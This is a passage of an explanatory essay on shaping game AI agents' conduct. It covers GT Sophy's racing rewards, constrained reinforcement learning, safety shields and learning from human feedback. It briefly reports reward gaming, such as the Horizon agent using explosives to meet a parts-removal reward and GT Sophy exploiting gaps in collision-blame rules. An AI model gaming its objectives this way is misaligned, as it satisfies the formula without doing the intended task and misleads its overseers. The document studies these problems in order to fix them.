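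The start of the race at Sarthe remained a problem throughout. Eight cars accelerated together from a standstill into a chicane, a tight sequence of bends. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through fairly smoothly, but the cars always bumped a lot when humans were in the field. The team tried many versions of the reward before finding a policy that started in a way the test drivers would accept without losing too many places. In October, GT Sophy drove the first 2,100 metres with this policy and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

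Despite the starting policy, the GT Sophy car at the front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off and fell to last place, though it recovered to win. The same drivers then ran a friendly rematch in which GT Sophy kept the starting policy throughout, and Wurman and colleagues report similar results. One friendly race is weak evidence, but it suggests that the gentler policy did little harm to GT Sophy's results.

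### The two exhibitions

Each exhibition had three races between four GT Sophy cars and four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. Points depended on finishing positions, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double.

| | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy's points | 70 | 104 |
| Human team's points | 86 | 52 |
| GT Sophy's collision penalties | 2, plus 1 warning | 2 (at Sarthe) |
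| Human team's penalties | 1 | 1, plus 2 warnings (at Sarthe) |

GT Sophy received more penalties for contact than the human drivers in July, and again at Sarthe in October. There were too few penalties to show that it drove worse than they did, but they are no evidence that it drove more cleanly. The races do show that a trained agent could beat champions while staying roughly within what stewards tolerate from people. Takuma Miyazono, one of the human drivers, said after the July races that he had felt "a kind of friendly rivalry" with it.

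The version that raced in July was in some ways too polite. The researchers told their reviewers that it was timid around other cars, and that it once slowed down and moved over at Sarthe to let Tomoaki Yamanaka pass.

In the 111 days before the rematch, the team changed the training scenarios, enlarged the network, improved the training opponents and made small adjustments to the reward. The results do not show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

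The reward also made GT Sophy too quick to attempt passes. J. Christian Gerdes, one of the reviewers, noticed that three GT Sophy cars running close together in a July race had fallen behind the others. He suspected that they were slowing one another down with badly timed attempts to pass, because the reward favours passing in the short term. A human would often follow the car ahead and wait. The October agent still took the first chance to pass on a straight, even if that left its opponent room to pass it back. It also fought aggressively to pass drivers who would soon have to slow down to serve a penalty. Every unnecessary attempt risks a collision, so better strategy would probably have improved its conduct as well.

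### GT Sophy in the shops

Gran Turismo 7 players could first race GT Sophy in February 2023, on four circuits. The permanent version that followed in November covered more than 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1, in March 2025, let players set up their own races with it, choosing the track, the cars and how fast the tyres wear. Version 3.0, in December 2025, came as part of a paid expansion with 50 new races, in which GT Sophy also takes part in practice and qualifying.

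Selling the agent to the public changed what counts as good conduct. The exhibition opponents were experts who knew racing conventions, but a beginner may brake in odd places and take a small bump as an attack. Sony AI writes in its history of the project that it trained version 2.1 for "greater levels of sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament", and that Polyphony Digital called the driving in version 3.0 its most authentic yet. Both companies are describing their own product, and the history includes no collision rates or player ratings to support these claims, so the exhibitions remain the better evidence about the agent's conduct.

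Sony has also gone back to assigning blame for collisions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the reward components for a later version of GT Sophy, which include "a complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault" and a constant penalty for any collision. The constant penalty should limit the damage if the agent finds a gap in the rules about fault.

### Manners that players can adjust

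If beginners and experts want different opponents, one set of reward weights can't suit them all. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the weights change how an agent drives in Gran Turismo 7. They fitted the weights for overtaking and collisions to 118 comparisons between recorded drives, once with aggressive driving as the preferred style and once with timid driving. They then trained new agents with the fitted weights and had them start last in a three-lap race against 19 built-in drivers.

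| | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Compared with the default agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | near zero | more collisions and more time off the track, no significant gain in final position |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | fewer collisions and overtaking attempts, significantly worse final position |

Timid driving led to worse finishing positions, but extra aggression didn't improve them. A car that hits others can spin, and one that cuts corners loses grip. This is encouraging for studios because it suggests that an agent can drive much less roughly without becoming slower. However, the comparison probably makes aggression look worse than it has to be, because the researchers picked the saved policies that best showed the intended style, and for the aggressive agents they favoured policies with many collisions.

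Training a separate agent for every taste would be expensive. In July 2026, Sony researchers described a way to train one agent that can change its style after training. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, split the reward into two parts:

$$r(s,a;\theta) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i \, r_{\text{style } i}(s,a)$$

One part of the reward is fixed and covers the task itself, such as winning the race. Each style also has its own reward, such as one for saving fuel, and the style parameter θ sets how much that reward counts. During training, the researchers pick new values of θ for each episode and include them in what the agent observes. The agent learns how to behave for each setting, so someone can later change its behaviour by changing θ.

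For aggressiveness in Gran Turismo, the parameters set the size of a penalty region around each opponent. One is a distance along the track, from 0 to 2 metres, and the other a distance to the side, from 0 to 1 metre. The agent loses points for each nearby opponent according to how far it intrudes:

$$P = \min(0,\, d_{\text{long}} - \xi_{\text{long}}) + \min(0,\, d_{\text{side}} - \xi_{\text{side}})$$

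The *d* terms are the gaps between the bodies of the two cars, and the ξ terms are the chosen margins. With a sideways margin of 0.75 metres, for example, a sideways gap of 0.5 metres contributes −0.25. This penalty starts before the cars touch and applies at every decision in which the agent drives too close, whereas GT Sophy's collision penalties in 2021 applied only on contact.

Capobianco and colleagues tested the margins in five-car races. Agents with small sideways margins overtook more when they started at the back and blocked more when they started at the front. They won more often from both positions but also collided more. Agents with large margins backed away when another car approached. A studio could let players set the margin with a slider, which would give them finer control than the "Limit Aggression" switch in earlier Forza games. The studio would still have to decide the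 slider's limits and whether one player may choose an aggressive opponent in a race with other players.

The researchers measured how quickly an agent can change style in a different game, Horizon Forbidden West, where it controlled the heroine in fights against animal-like machines. It took 3.5 decisions on average to comply with a request to change weapons, or 0.7 seconds at five decisions a second. They don't report how quickly an agent changes its aggressiveness in racing, but a car at 180 km/h would cover 35 metres in 0.7 seconds. A player who found an opponent too rough could probably make it less aggressive before the next corner, but not during a collision.

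The Horizon agent also found a new loophole. One group of styles rewarded it for removing parts from enemy machines, which a skilled player can do by carefully shooting them off. The reward counted a part as removed whether the agent detached or destroyed it, so the agent used explosive ammunition and often blew off several parts at once. It removed about twice as many parts as it did under other styles. This harmed nobody, but the agent had satisfied the formula with a method the researchers themselves call crude, much as GT Sophy found contact that the rules about blame didn't cover.

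No people raced or fought the agents in these experiments. The racing agents competed against other agents, and the Horizon agent fought the game's own machines in 57,000 battles. The results show that the agent follows its style settings, but not that a person would find the polite setting polite, or that the agent would stay polite around someone who drives unlike any agent.

### One game and its unwritten standards

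In the *Peer Review File*, a reviewer for *Nature* wrote that human expertise seemed to have gone into everything, including the reward, the training opponents and the choice of the final policy, and that there was no sign the set-up would work for any other task. The researchers replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody has defined sportsmanship precisely, and because people drive differently from the agents used in training. They added that other systems that work closely with people will need human involvement too.

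Later work partly addresses the complaint. Lee and colleagues reused most of the reward's design for an agent that sees the track through a camera, and Sony has extended GT Sophy to more than 500 cars. The coachable agents show that the training method also works in an action game and for a simulated walking figure, but the researchers had to write new rewards for each. Even within Gran Turismo, Sarthe needed a collision penalty that the other two tracks didn't. The training method transfers to other games much better than the list of penalties, so a studio making a shooter would have to work out what counts as bullying in its game and how heavily to penalise it.

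Tuning penalties by training agents is slow. Each experiment with GT Sophy in traffic took around 20 PlayStations and 7 to 12 days, so the team couldn't try many versions of a penalty. Setting weights without training an agent to check them is unreliable. Muslimani and colleagues asked RL practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for a simple moon-landing game so that it matched an expert's preferences. Five of them could see only how their weights scored pairs of recorded landings. They changed the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final choices landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the game's standard reward. Six others also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. The groups were small, but all the participants had advanced degrees and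 used RL in their work, and most game designers would presumably find the task harder.

The objection about unwritten standards is more serious. One reviewer asked what "unsportsmanlike" meant, and the researchers answered that the term has no precise definition. They had relied on rough measures that pointed in the right direction and on the impressions of very good drivers.

However, a reward doesn't have to capture the whole standard. Sony's reward only had to be good enough for training to produce some well-behaved policies, which people who knew the standard could then recognise. This approach worked well for an exhibition, where the test drivers, stewards and opponents all belonged to the same racing culture. It gives less assurance in a game with millions of players, because a few expert drivers in Tokyo can't tell us what a ten-year-old will find fair.

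However well the weights are chosen, an agent will still incur a penalty whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. In the overtaking example, even with a penalty of 1,520 points, the agent will still take a small risk of hitting someone. That is acceptable for a bump in a race, because human drivers take small risks too. But a penalty is a poor way to handle conduct that a studio wants to rule out altogether, such as a character making sexual remarks to a child, because no amount of good play should make up for the harm.

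## The case for setting limits outside the reward

Designers often know how much of a behaviour they will tolerate but not how many points to deduct for it. A racing designer might decide that an opponent may touch other cars in at most 1% of its decisions. To enforce that with a penalty, the designer would have to guess its size, train an agent for a week or more, count the collisions and guess again. The main argument for limits is that designers should state the frequency, which they understand, and let software work out the penalty.

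A limit also rules out the trade-offs that a penalty allows, because an agent that exceeds a limit has failed no matter how many races it wins. Software can apply a limit during training, by constraining the policy, or during play, by using a shield that blocks particular actions.

### Letting training set the penalty

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds costs, each with its own limit:

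$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the average return of policy π, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the average amount of cost *k* it incurs, and $d_k$ is the limit on that cost. The best policy is the one with the highest return among those that stay within every limit.

The usual way to find it is the Lagrangian method, which gives each cost a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training then alternates between two steps. It improves the policy as if the reward for each step were

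$$R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$$

which is an ordinary reward with penalties. Then it compares each cost with its limit and changes the penalty accordingly, with β setting the size of the change:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \beta\,(J_{C_k} - d_k)\big)$$

Suppose the limit on contact is 1% of decisions, the agent is in contact during 5% of them, the current multiplier is 2 and β is 10 (the multiplier and β values are made up). The new multiplier is 2 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 2.4, so the penalty for contact rises from 2 points to 2.4. If the contact rate then drops to 0.5%, the next update gives 2.4 + 10 × (0.005 − 0.01) = 2.35. The penalty keeps rising while the contact rate is above the limit and falls when the rate is below it.

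Sony's engineers made this kind of adjustment to GT Sophy by hand, from one agent to the next, whereas the Lagrangian method makes it thousands of times within a single training run. But the method still works through penalties, and nothing enforces the limit once training ends. A policy that touched other cars 1% of the time in training may do so more often against people who drive differently from its training opponents.

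### Penalties and limits compared

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) tested the argument on the kind of task a game character has to do. Roy and Girgis did the work as interns at La Forge, the research lab of the game publisher Ubisoft. Their agent had to walk to a green tile in a small map called Arena. On the way it had to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and keep its energy from running out 99% of the time.

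The researchers first tried penalties. For each requirement, they chose seven penalty sizes, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and they trained a separate agent for each combination.

| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them all and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking, so agents learned to do it under all seven penalties. The lava was in the way, so agents walked through it when the penalty was too small and neglected the goal when the penalty was too large.

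The zero in the last row shows that a coarse search failed, but it doesn't prove that no penalties would work. The seven penalty sizes tested are far apart, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a smarter search would help. Still, few studios could afford 343 training runs to tune how one character moves across a room.

The researchers then switched to limits, with three changes to the standard method. The first was to restrict costs to indicators, which are 1 at any step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. An indicator's average is the share of time that the behaviour occurs, so a designer who wants the agent in lava at most 1% of the time sets the limit to 0.01. Limits on other kinds of cost can be as hard to choose as penalties. In an earlier project, researchers first had to train an agent without limits to see what range of costs was normal.

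The next change deals with limits that an agent takes a long time to satisfy. While a limit is unmet, its multiplier keeps growing and can ruin training. In one experiment, an agent was told never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and a feasible rule replaced this one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier was so large that learning broke down and performance collapsed. The change normalises the weights on the limits and the main reward so that they always add up to one. An unmet limit can still dominate training, but it can't make the updates ever larger.

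Normalising the weights made another problem worse. With five limits at once, including new ones on speed and on time spent in the air, the agent obeyed them all but never learned to reach the goal. Nearly all the weight had gone to the limits, and the agent had settled into a trivial routine, much like the GT Sophy that parked at the roadside. The researchers therefore also required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. They gave the main reward this requirement's weight whenever it was larger than the reward's own, a method they call a bootstrap constraint. The agent could now break some limits early in training while it learned to navigate, and fix the violations later. By the end of 10 million steps it reached the goal and met all five limits, on average over five training runs.

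A harder test used OpenWorld, a map with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent had four limits there, including a stricter 0.1% limit for lava, and had to reach its goal in only 80% of episodes. It met these requirements within 50 million steps.

These results are good evidence that several limits are easier to specify than several penalties. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents in the penalty search trained for only 3 million steps each. More importantly, neither map had any people to offend, and the game could detect lava and low energy exactly. Roy (2024) later concluded in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there is no universal solution to specifying rewards and that developers have to choose the tools that suit each application.

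Designers don't always know the right frequency either. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop agents in 3D games from shaking and spinning in ways that unsettle human players. In a game about collecting bananas, the agent needed to shake a little to play well, and nobody could say how much without experiments. They instead trained the agent to shake and spin as little as possible while keeping its score above a floor. They suggest setting the floor at 80% of an unrestricted agent's best score. Their agents shook and spun much less and performed about as well.

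Designers can require a minimum score and have the agent reduce unwanted behaviour as far as that score allows. This approach suits a habit that merely looks odd, but with ramming it would let an agent do as much harm as it needed to reach the score. For the worst conduct, designers can easily specify a frequency, because the right number is zero.

### Blocking actions during play

Training can make an action very unlikely, but a studio that wants it never to happen has to block it during play. One simple way is an action mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden before the policy chooses. A cap on speed is just as simple, because the software only has to count actions. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes reached 900 or 1,500 actions a minute, while human players reach 600 at most. Its developers capped the rate to make the contest fairer,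 as Ho and colleagues recount.

Many harms have to be prevented well before they happen. If a car is speeding towards a cliff, blocking the last action before it goes over is useless because the brakes can no longer stop it in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields that act early enough. The designer supplies a rule and a simplified model of how the game can unfold. Before play starts, software uses the model to find every situation from which the agent can keep to the rule even if its surroundings always respond in the worst possible way. The shield then allows only actions that keep the agent within that set of situations.

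One example is a water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and once the valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield keeps a closed valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because those three seconds could add 6 litres.

A shield can remove unsafe options before the policy chooses, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. A studio could add the second kind of shield to an agent it has already trained. Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in several small environments. In a grid where another agent circled the centre, the shielded agents never crashed and tended to learn faster. In Seaquest, an old submarine game, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent broke neither rule and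 scored as well as it did without the shield.

A shield that corrects the agent throughout training may have to stay in place permanently. If the agent earns the normal reward whenever the shield replaces a bad choice, the reward does not discourage that choice. A studio that removed the shield to save computing time could release an agent that behaves worse than any the studio had seen.

Newer shields allow for chance. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then plays as safely as it can:

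$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

The sum runs over the situations *s′* that could follow, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability, under any policy, of breaking the rule from there. With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows an action with a 4% risk and blocks one with a 6% risk. If every action is over the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

Pranger and Könighofer treat other characters as adversaries who will do whatever is worst for the agent. In one of their grids, an opponent patrolled the route to the goal. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal while avoiding the opponent, but the opponent caught the unshielded agent repeatedly throughout training.

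Their software computes a risk for every action in every situation, so it works only for small games. If each of eight racing cars could be in just 1,000 combinations of position and speed, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> situations. A racing shield therefore has to estimate risk with a neural network, and its guarantee is only as good as the estimate. Computing speed is less of an obstacle. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) ran a learned shield in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa 30 times a second, three times as often as GT Sophy acts.

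### What a shield must predict about the player

A shield needs to predict what a player could do in the time the agent would need to avoid harming them. Suppose an agent is following a human's car at 180 km/h and starts braking a tenth of a second after the human does. If both cars brake equally hard, the agent needs a gap of 5 metres to be sure of avoiding a collision. If the human's car can brake at 12 m/s² and the agent's at only 10 m/s², the agent needs almost 26 metres. That gap covers the worst case, in which the human's car brakes to a halt for no reason and the agent can't steer around it. An agent that always kept this gap could hardly attempt a slingshot pass.

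Assuming the worst about people can make an agent far too cautious, a problem that Oh and colleagues note in earlier work on robots. It can also make a rule impossible to keep. For example, the agent can't guarantee a race without contact, because a human can always drive into it from behind. The shield needs a narrower rule about things the agent controls, such as never following too closely to stop in time.

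The alternative is to predict what the player will probably do. This allows closer racing, but a model based on experienced drivers will be wrong about a beginner who brakes in the middle of a straight. The prediction also has to cover how the player reacts to the agent, since a driver may give way when a rival pulls alongside or may turn in anyway.

A shield also has to look far enough ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, note that shields that work without a complete model of the environment typically look only one or a few steps ahead. They trained a network to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre will finish safely, which seems a natural way to judge an overtaking attempt. In simulated navigation tasks, training with their shield was considerably safer than training with a step-by-step shield, and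 the agent performed equally well.

A shield could also adapt to the player. Oh and colleagues cite methods that relax a robot's safety margins as it becomes less uncertain about the person nearby. A racing agent could likewise give an unfamiliar player plenty of room on the first lap and race more closely once that player had braked in sensible places for a while.

### Changing a trained agent without retraining it

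A studio may discover only after training what it should have limited. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a way to add a requirement to a finished policy while it drives. They tested it by trying to keep the first version of GT Sophy on the course, since that agent was skilful enough to cut across the grass without losing control.

For each decision, the policy proposes a short sequence of actions, and a learned model of the car predicts where they would lead. A planner then tries many random variations on the sequence and gives each one a score:

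$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t \big( r_{\text{added}}(x_t,u_t) + \omega \log \pi(u_t \mid x_t) \big)$$

The first term rewards meeting the new requirement. The second is larger for actions the original policy would likely choose in the same situation, and ω sets how much this term counts. The planner blends the variations, giving the most weight to those with the best scores.

The second term preserves GT Sophy's skill, even though the planner has no access to the original reward. Without the second term, the car went off the track at the first corner and couldn't complete a lap.

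| | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off the course per lap | Laps of driving data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GT Sophy | 117.8 | 93.1 | – |
| With the planner | 123.3 | 9.0 | about 2,000 |
| With the planner, after fine-tuning | 122.9 | 4.4 | about 2,100 |
| Retrained with Residual-SAC | 130.0 | 0.9 | more than 80,000 |

Residual-SAC, the method in the last row, trains a new policy on top of the old one. Sony AI compares Residual-SAC's 80,000 laps with "as few as 100" for the planner, but those 100 laps cover only the fine-tuning, and the planner's model of the car took about 2,000 more. Even with those included, the planner needed less than 3% as much data. After 2,000 laps of training, the retrained agent still couldn't finish a lap.

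The planner cut the time GT Sophy spent off the course by 95% and made each lap about five seconds slower. GT Sophy still left the course sometimes, because the new requirement is a reward that the planner weighs against what the agent had already learned. A studio can therefore use the planner to correct an agent quickly, but not to guarantee how it behaves. The edge of a track is also fixed, whereas people move, so the planner would need a model that predicts how they drive to keep a safe distance from them.

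### Average limits and individual players

A limit on an average can allow severe harm to one person. Suppose 100 people each race an agent for ten minutes, and the limit allows contact 1% of the time, or ten minutes in total. The agent could leave 99 people alone and ram the last one for the whole race. An indicator cost also does not measure force, so a light tap and a violent crash count the same if they last equally long.

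Designers can fix part of this by applying the limit to each race separately and by setting a stricter limit for heavy contact. It is harder to deal with the fact that the same behaviour can suit one player and harm another. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to measure this, which they developed for medicine. They compare the outcome *Y(a)* of the chosen action with the outcome *Y(a′)* that the same person would have had under an alternative. The harm rate is the share of people in situation *x* who end up worse off:

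$$\text{HR} = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big)$$

The harm value is the average amount lost, counting people who aren't harmed as zero:

$$\text{HV} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, Y(a') - Y(a)) \mid x\big]$$

In one example, a doctor chooses between surgery and medication for four patients, twice in a row. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, with a harm rate of 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives 29, with a harm rate of 1/4. The total alone doesn't show that the extra point comes with twice the harm rate.

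A game studio could face the same choice. Suppose players rate a rough opponent 7 out of 10 on average and a gentle one 6, with a standard deviation of 2 for each. The rough opponent has the higher average, but the formula that Li and colleagues use for normally distributed outcomes gives a harm rate of 36% if players' ratings of the two opponents are uncorrelated, and 13% if the correlation is 0.9.

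Nobody can tell which is right from data in which each player met only one opponent. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see how much the answer changes. A studio can do better by asking the same people to race both opponents, whereas a doctor can't see how a patient who had surgery would have done without it.

The harm rate and harm value help identify who loses from a design, but they don't solve rare, severe harm. If one player in 1,000 loses 8 points of enjoyment and nobody else loses any, the harm rate is 0.1% and the harm value is 0.008, which both look negligible. Li and colleagues also train their policies by subtracting a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome, so a large enough benefit to most people can still outweigh harm to a few. Protecting that one player requires a limit that applies to each person.

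### Detection and overcaution

Every limit depends on software that can detect what the limit forbids. Detection is easier in games than in most settings because a studio has exact data on every position, speed and contact. But the data don't show who was to blame for a collision, and Sony's researchers struggled to define blame for GT Sophy.

A faulty detector causes the same trouble in a limit as in a reward. The agent can freely do anything the detector misses. For example, an agent with a strict limit on contact might learn to crowd people off the road without touching them. If the detector counts collisions that other drivers cause, the agent may become timid, as the early versions of GT Sophy did.

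Designers can avoid part of the problem by limiting easily measured things that usually lead to trouble, such as closing speed or the gap to the car ahead. These limits will sometimes forbid a fair move or allow an unfair one, but they don't require the software to decide whose fault a collision was.

A cautious shield can spoil a race even when its detector works perfectly, because players can steer at an agent that always backs away and take its place. A shield can also intervene poorly. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or switch to a fixed fallback, without regard to how the agent performs afterwards. Their shield simulates the safe options a short way ahead and steers the agent towards the better ones, which improved performance in simple grid worlds and kept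 the safety guarantee.

The best evidence from people comes from the Assetto Corsa experiment, although the shield there corrected human driving rather than a learned agent's. Oh and colleagues had 83 people drive at Silverstone against one computer-controlled car. One group had no help. A second had a conventional shield that took over completely at the last possible moment. A third had a shield that stepped in earlier and changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs as little as it could. Both shields used the same learned estimate of danger, so they differed only in how they intervened.

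Drivers with the gentler shield had fewer accidents and were more satisfied than drivers without help, and they felt no less in control. Compared with the conventional shield, the gentler one was at least as safe, made the drive smoother and gave drivers a greater sense of control. Both shields used the same danger estimate, so the complaint that shields spoil driving seems to be partly about abrupt corrections, which designers can fix.

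An opponent that eases off early would probably also be more pleasant to race than one that brakes suddenly, but this experiment didn't test that. People could still exploit an agent that brakes smoothly, because it still gives up its place. A shield that only stops the agent from starting dangerous moves, such as diving into a gap that is about to close, helps more because the agent can hold its line when someone steers at it. Some of those people will then hit the agent, and a steward would have to decide whether it should have moved.

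## The case for learning from people's judgement and intervention

A race steward can watch a replay and decide who caused a collision, but when Sony's researchers tried to write rules for blame, GT Sophy's driving kept exposing gaps in them. People recognise much good conduct when they see it but can't write it down as rules, so a studio might do better to train an agent on people's reactions than to keep guessing at penalties and limits.

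In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgement to train an agent in Enduro, an old racing game about overtaking, to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. They compared about 1,300 pairs of short clips, picking the better one each time. The agent learned to drive almost exactly alongside other cars for much of the game, though changes in the background confused it. A designer who knew every car's position could probably have written a formula for this. The approach matters more for behaviour that has no obvious formula, such as doing what a stranger asks.

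### Four ways to take part

| | What the person does | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | plays the game | the person's actions |
| Judging | scores or compares the agent's behaviour | the scores or comparisons |
| Taking over | seizes the controls when the agent goes wrong, then hands them back | the corrections, and sometimes the moment of takeover |
| Blocking | vetoes an action before it happens | the vetoes |

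Demonstration is the simplest way for people to teach an agent, but an agent that only imitates will copy people's faults, as the AI drivers in earlier Forza games did. It also learns little about recovering from its own mistakes, because good players rarely make similar ones.

Takeovers give the agent that practice. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics paper, describes several versions. In one, an expert says what they would have done in the situations the agent reached. In another, a supervisor decides when to take control. A third treats the start of each takeover as a negative reward, so the agent can learn from it even if the supervisor then steers badly. Most of these systems need someone to watch constantly. *UniIntervene++* instead trains a second agent to decide when to step in and when to hand back control, and keeps a human as backup.

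In early work on learning from human judgement, people scored an agent while it acted. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the agent learned to predict its trainer's scores and chose actions it expected to score well. This assumes that the same action always deserves the same score. But *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that people's feedback depends on how well the agent currently behaves. A driving instructor might praise a beginner for braking at all and criticise the same braking a month later.

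The researchers' method, COACH, therefore treats a score as an estimate of the "advantage", or how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH could still learn poorly under three kinds of feedback that trainers might plausibly give. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under all three.

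COACH learns only while a trainer gives feedback. This is manageable when teaching a robot to follow someone, but Christiano and colleagues point out that an agent may need thousands of hours of experience to play an Atari game well.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Their solution was a reward model, a network that learns to predict human judgements and then serves as the reward. While the agent plays and collects reward from the model, the software picks pairs of clips for a person to compare, and the model adjusts to fit the person's answers. The model scores all of the agent's play, though people see less than 1% of it.

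The model gives each moment a predicted reward $\hat r$. The total over a clip determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

$$\hat P[\text{clip 1 preferred}] = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}$$

If two clips have equal totals, the model predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time. A 1-point lead raises this to 73% for the clip that is ahead. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win.

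Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer. Agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary RL on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the normal version of Enduro, an agent trained on people's feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score with a comparable learning algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to judge.

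The comparisons also have to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the same volley repeated endlessly. The model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent had begun to behave in ways that nobody had judged.

### The Playhouse

DeepMind's Playhouse project used human judgement to train an agent that plays with a person in real time. The Playhouse is a virtual home full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, follows the instructions or answers the questions. Both players can move around, handle objects and type messages. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers trained an agent to be the solver.

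DeepMind began by recording pairs of people in five-minute sessions, in which a setter made requests of a solver. Some setters could ask for anything, while others had a prompt, such as asking the solver to hand them something. The agent learned to imitate the solvers. DeepMind says this stage was essential because an untrained agent moves randomly and talks nonsense, which leaves people with nothing useful to judge.

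Next, people played as setters with the imitation agent as solver. In some sessions, a second person watched from the agent's point of view, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. These sessions produced recordings of both the agent's mistakes and people's corrections.

Raters then watched recordings and marked the moments when the solver made progress or an error. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf, picking up the duck was progress and wandering into the wrong room was an error. They made 5,104,000 marks across 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

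The researchers didn't ask raters to compare two episodes, because one might be about stacking toys and the other about the colour of a sofa. They compared moments within the same episode instead. A network assigns a utility *U* to everything that has happened up to a given time. For two times, $t_1$ and a later $t_2$, the loss that training tries to reduce depends on the marks between them:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1}) & \text{only progress marks} \\ -\ln \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2}) & \text{only error marks} \\ C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2 & \text{no marks} \end{cases}$$

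Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in utility into a probability, and *C* sets how strongly training favours a constant utility when nothing notable happens. Training ignores pairs of times with both kinds of mark between them. The researchers call this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the agent picks up the duck and a rater marks progress (the utilities here are made up). If the network gives a utility of 1.0 before and 1.5 after, the predicted probability that the later moment is better is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Training widens the gap between the utilities, and at 1.0 and 3.0 the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the rater had marked an error instead, the original utilities would give a loss of 0.97, and training would lower the later utility.

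The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Picking up the duck now earns 2 points in total. If dropping it returns the utility to 1.0, the agent loses those 2 points, just as GT Sophy lost its passing bonus when an opponent regained the ground. The protection against endless repetition is weaker here because the utility comes from a network that takes the whole episode as input, so the utility is not guaranteed to return to exactly its earlier value.

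In the last stage, the agent trained with RL on this reward while continuing to imitate people. RL needs far more practice than human setters could supply, so the researchers recreated the starting layout of recorded sessions and replayed the setter's movements and words while the agent acted freely.

### How well the Playhouse agents did

New human setters judged the finished agent successful in 89% of live sessions, about 92% of the success rate of human solvers. It did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone and finished tasks sooner. An imitation agent more than twice as large still did worse on a set of recorded test scenarios.

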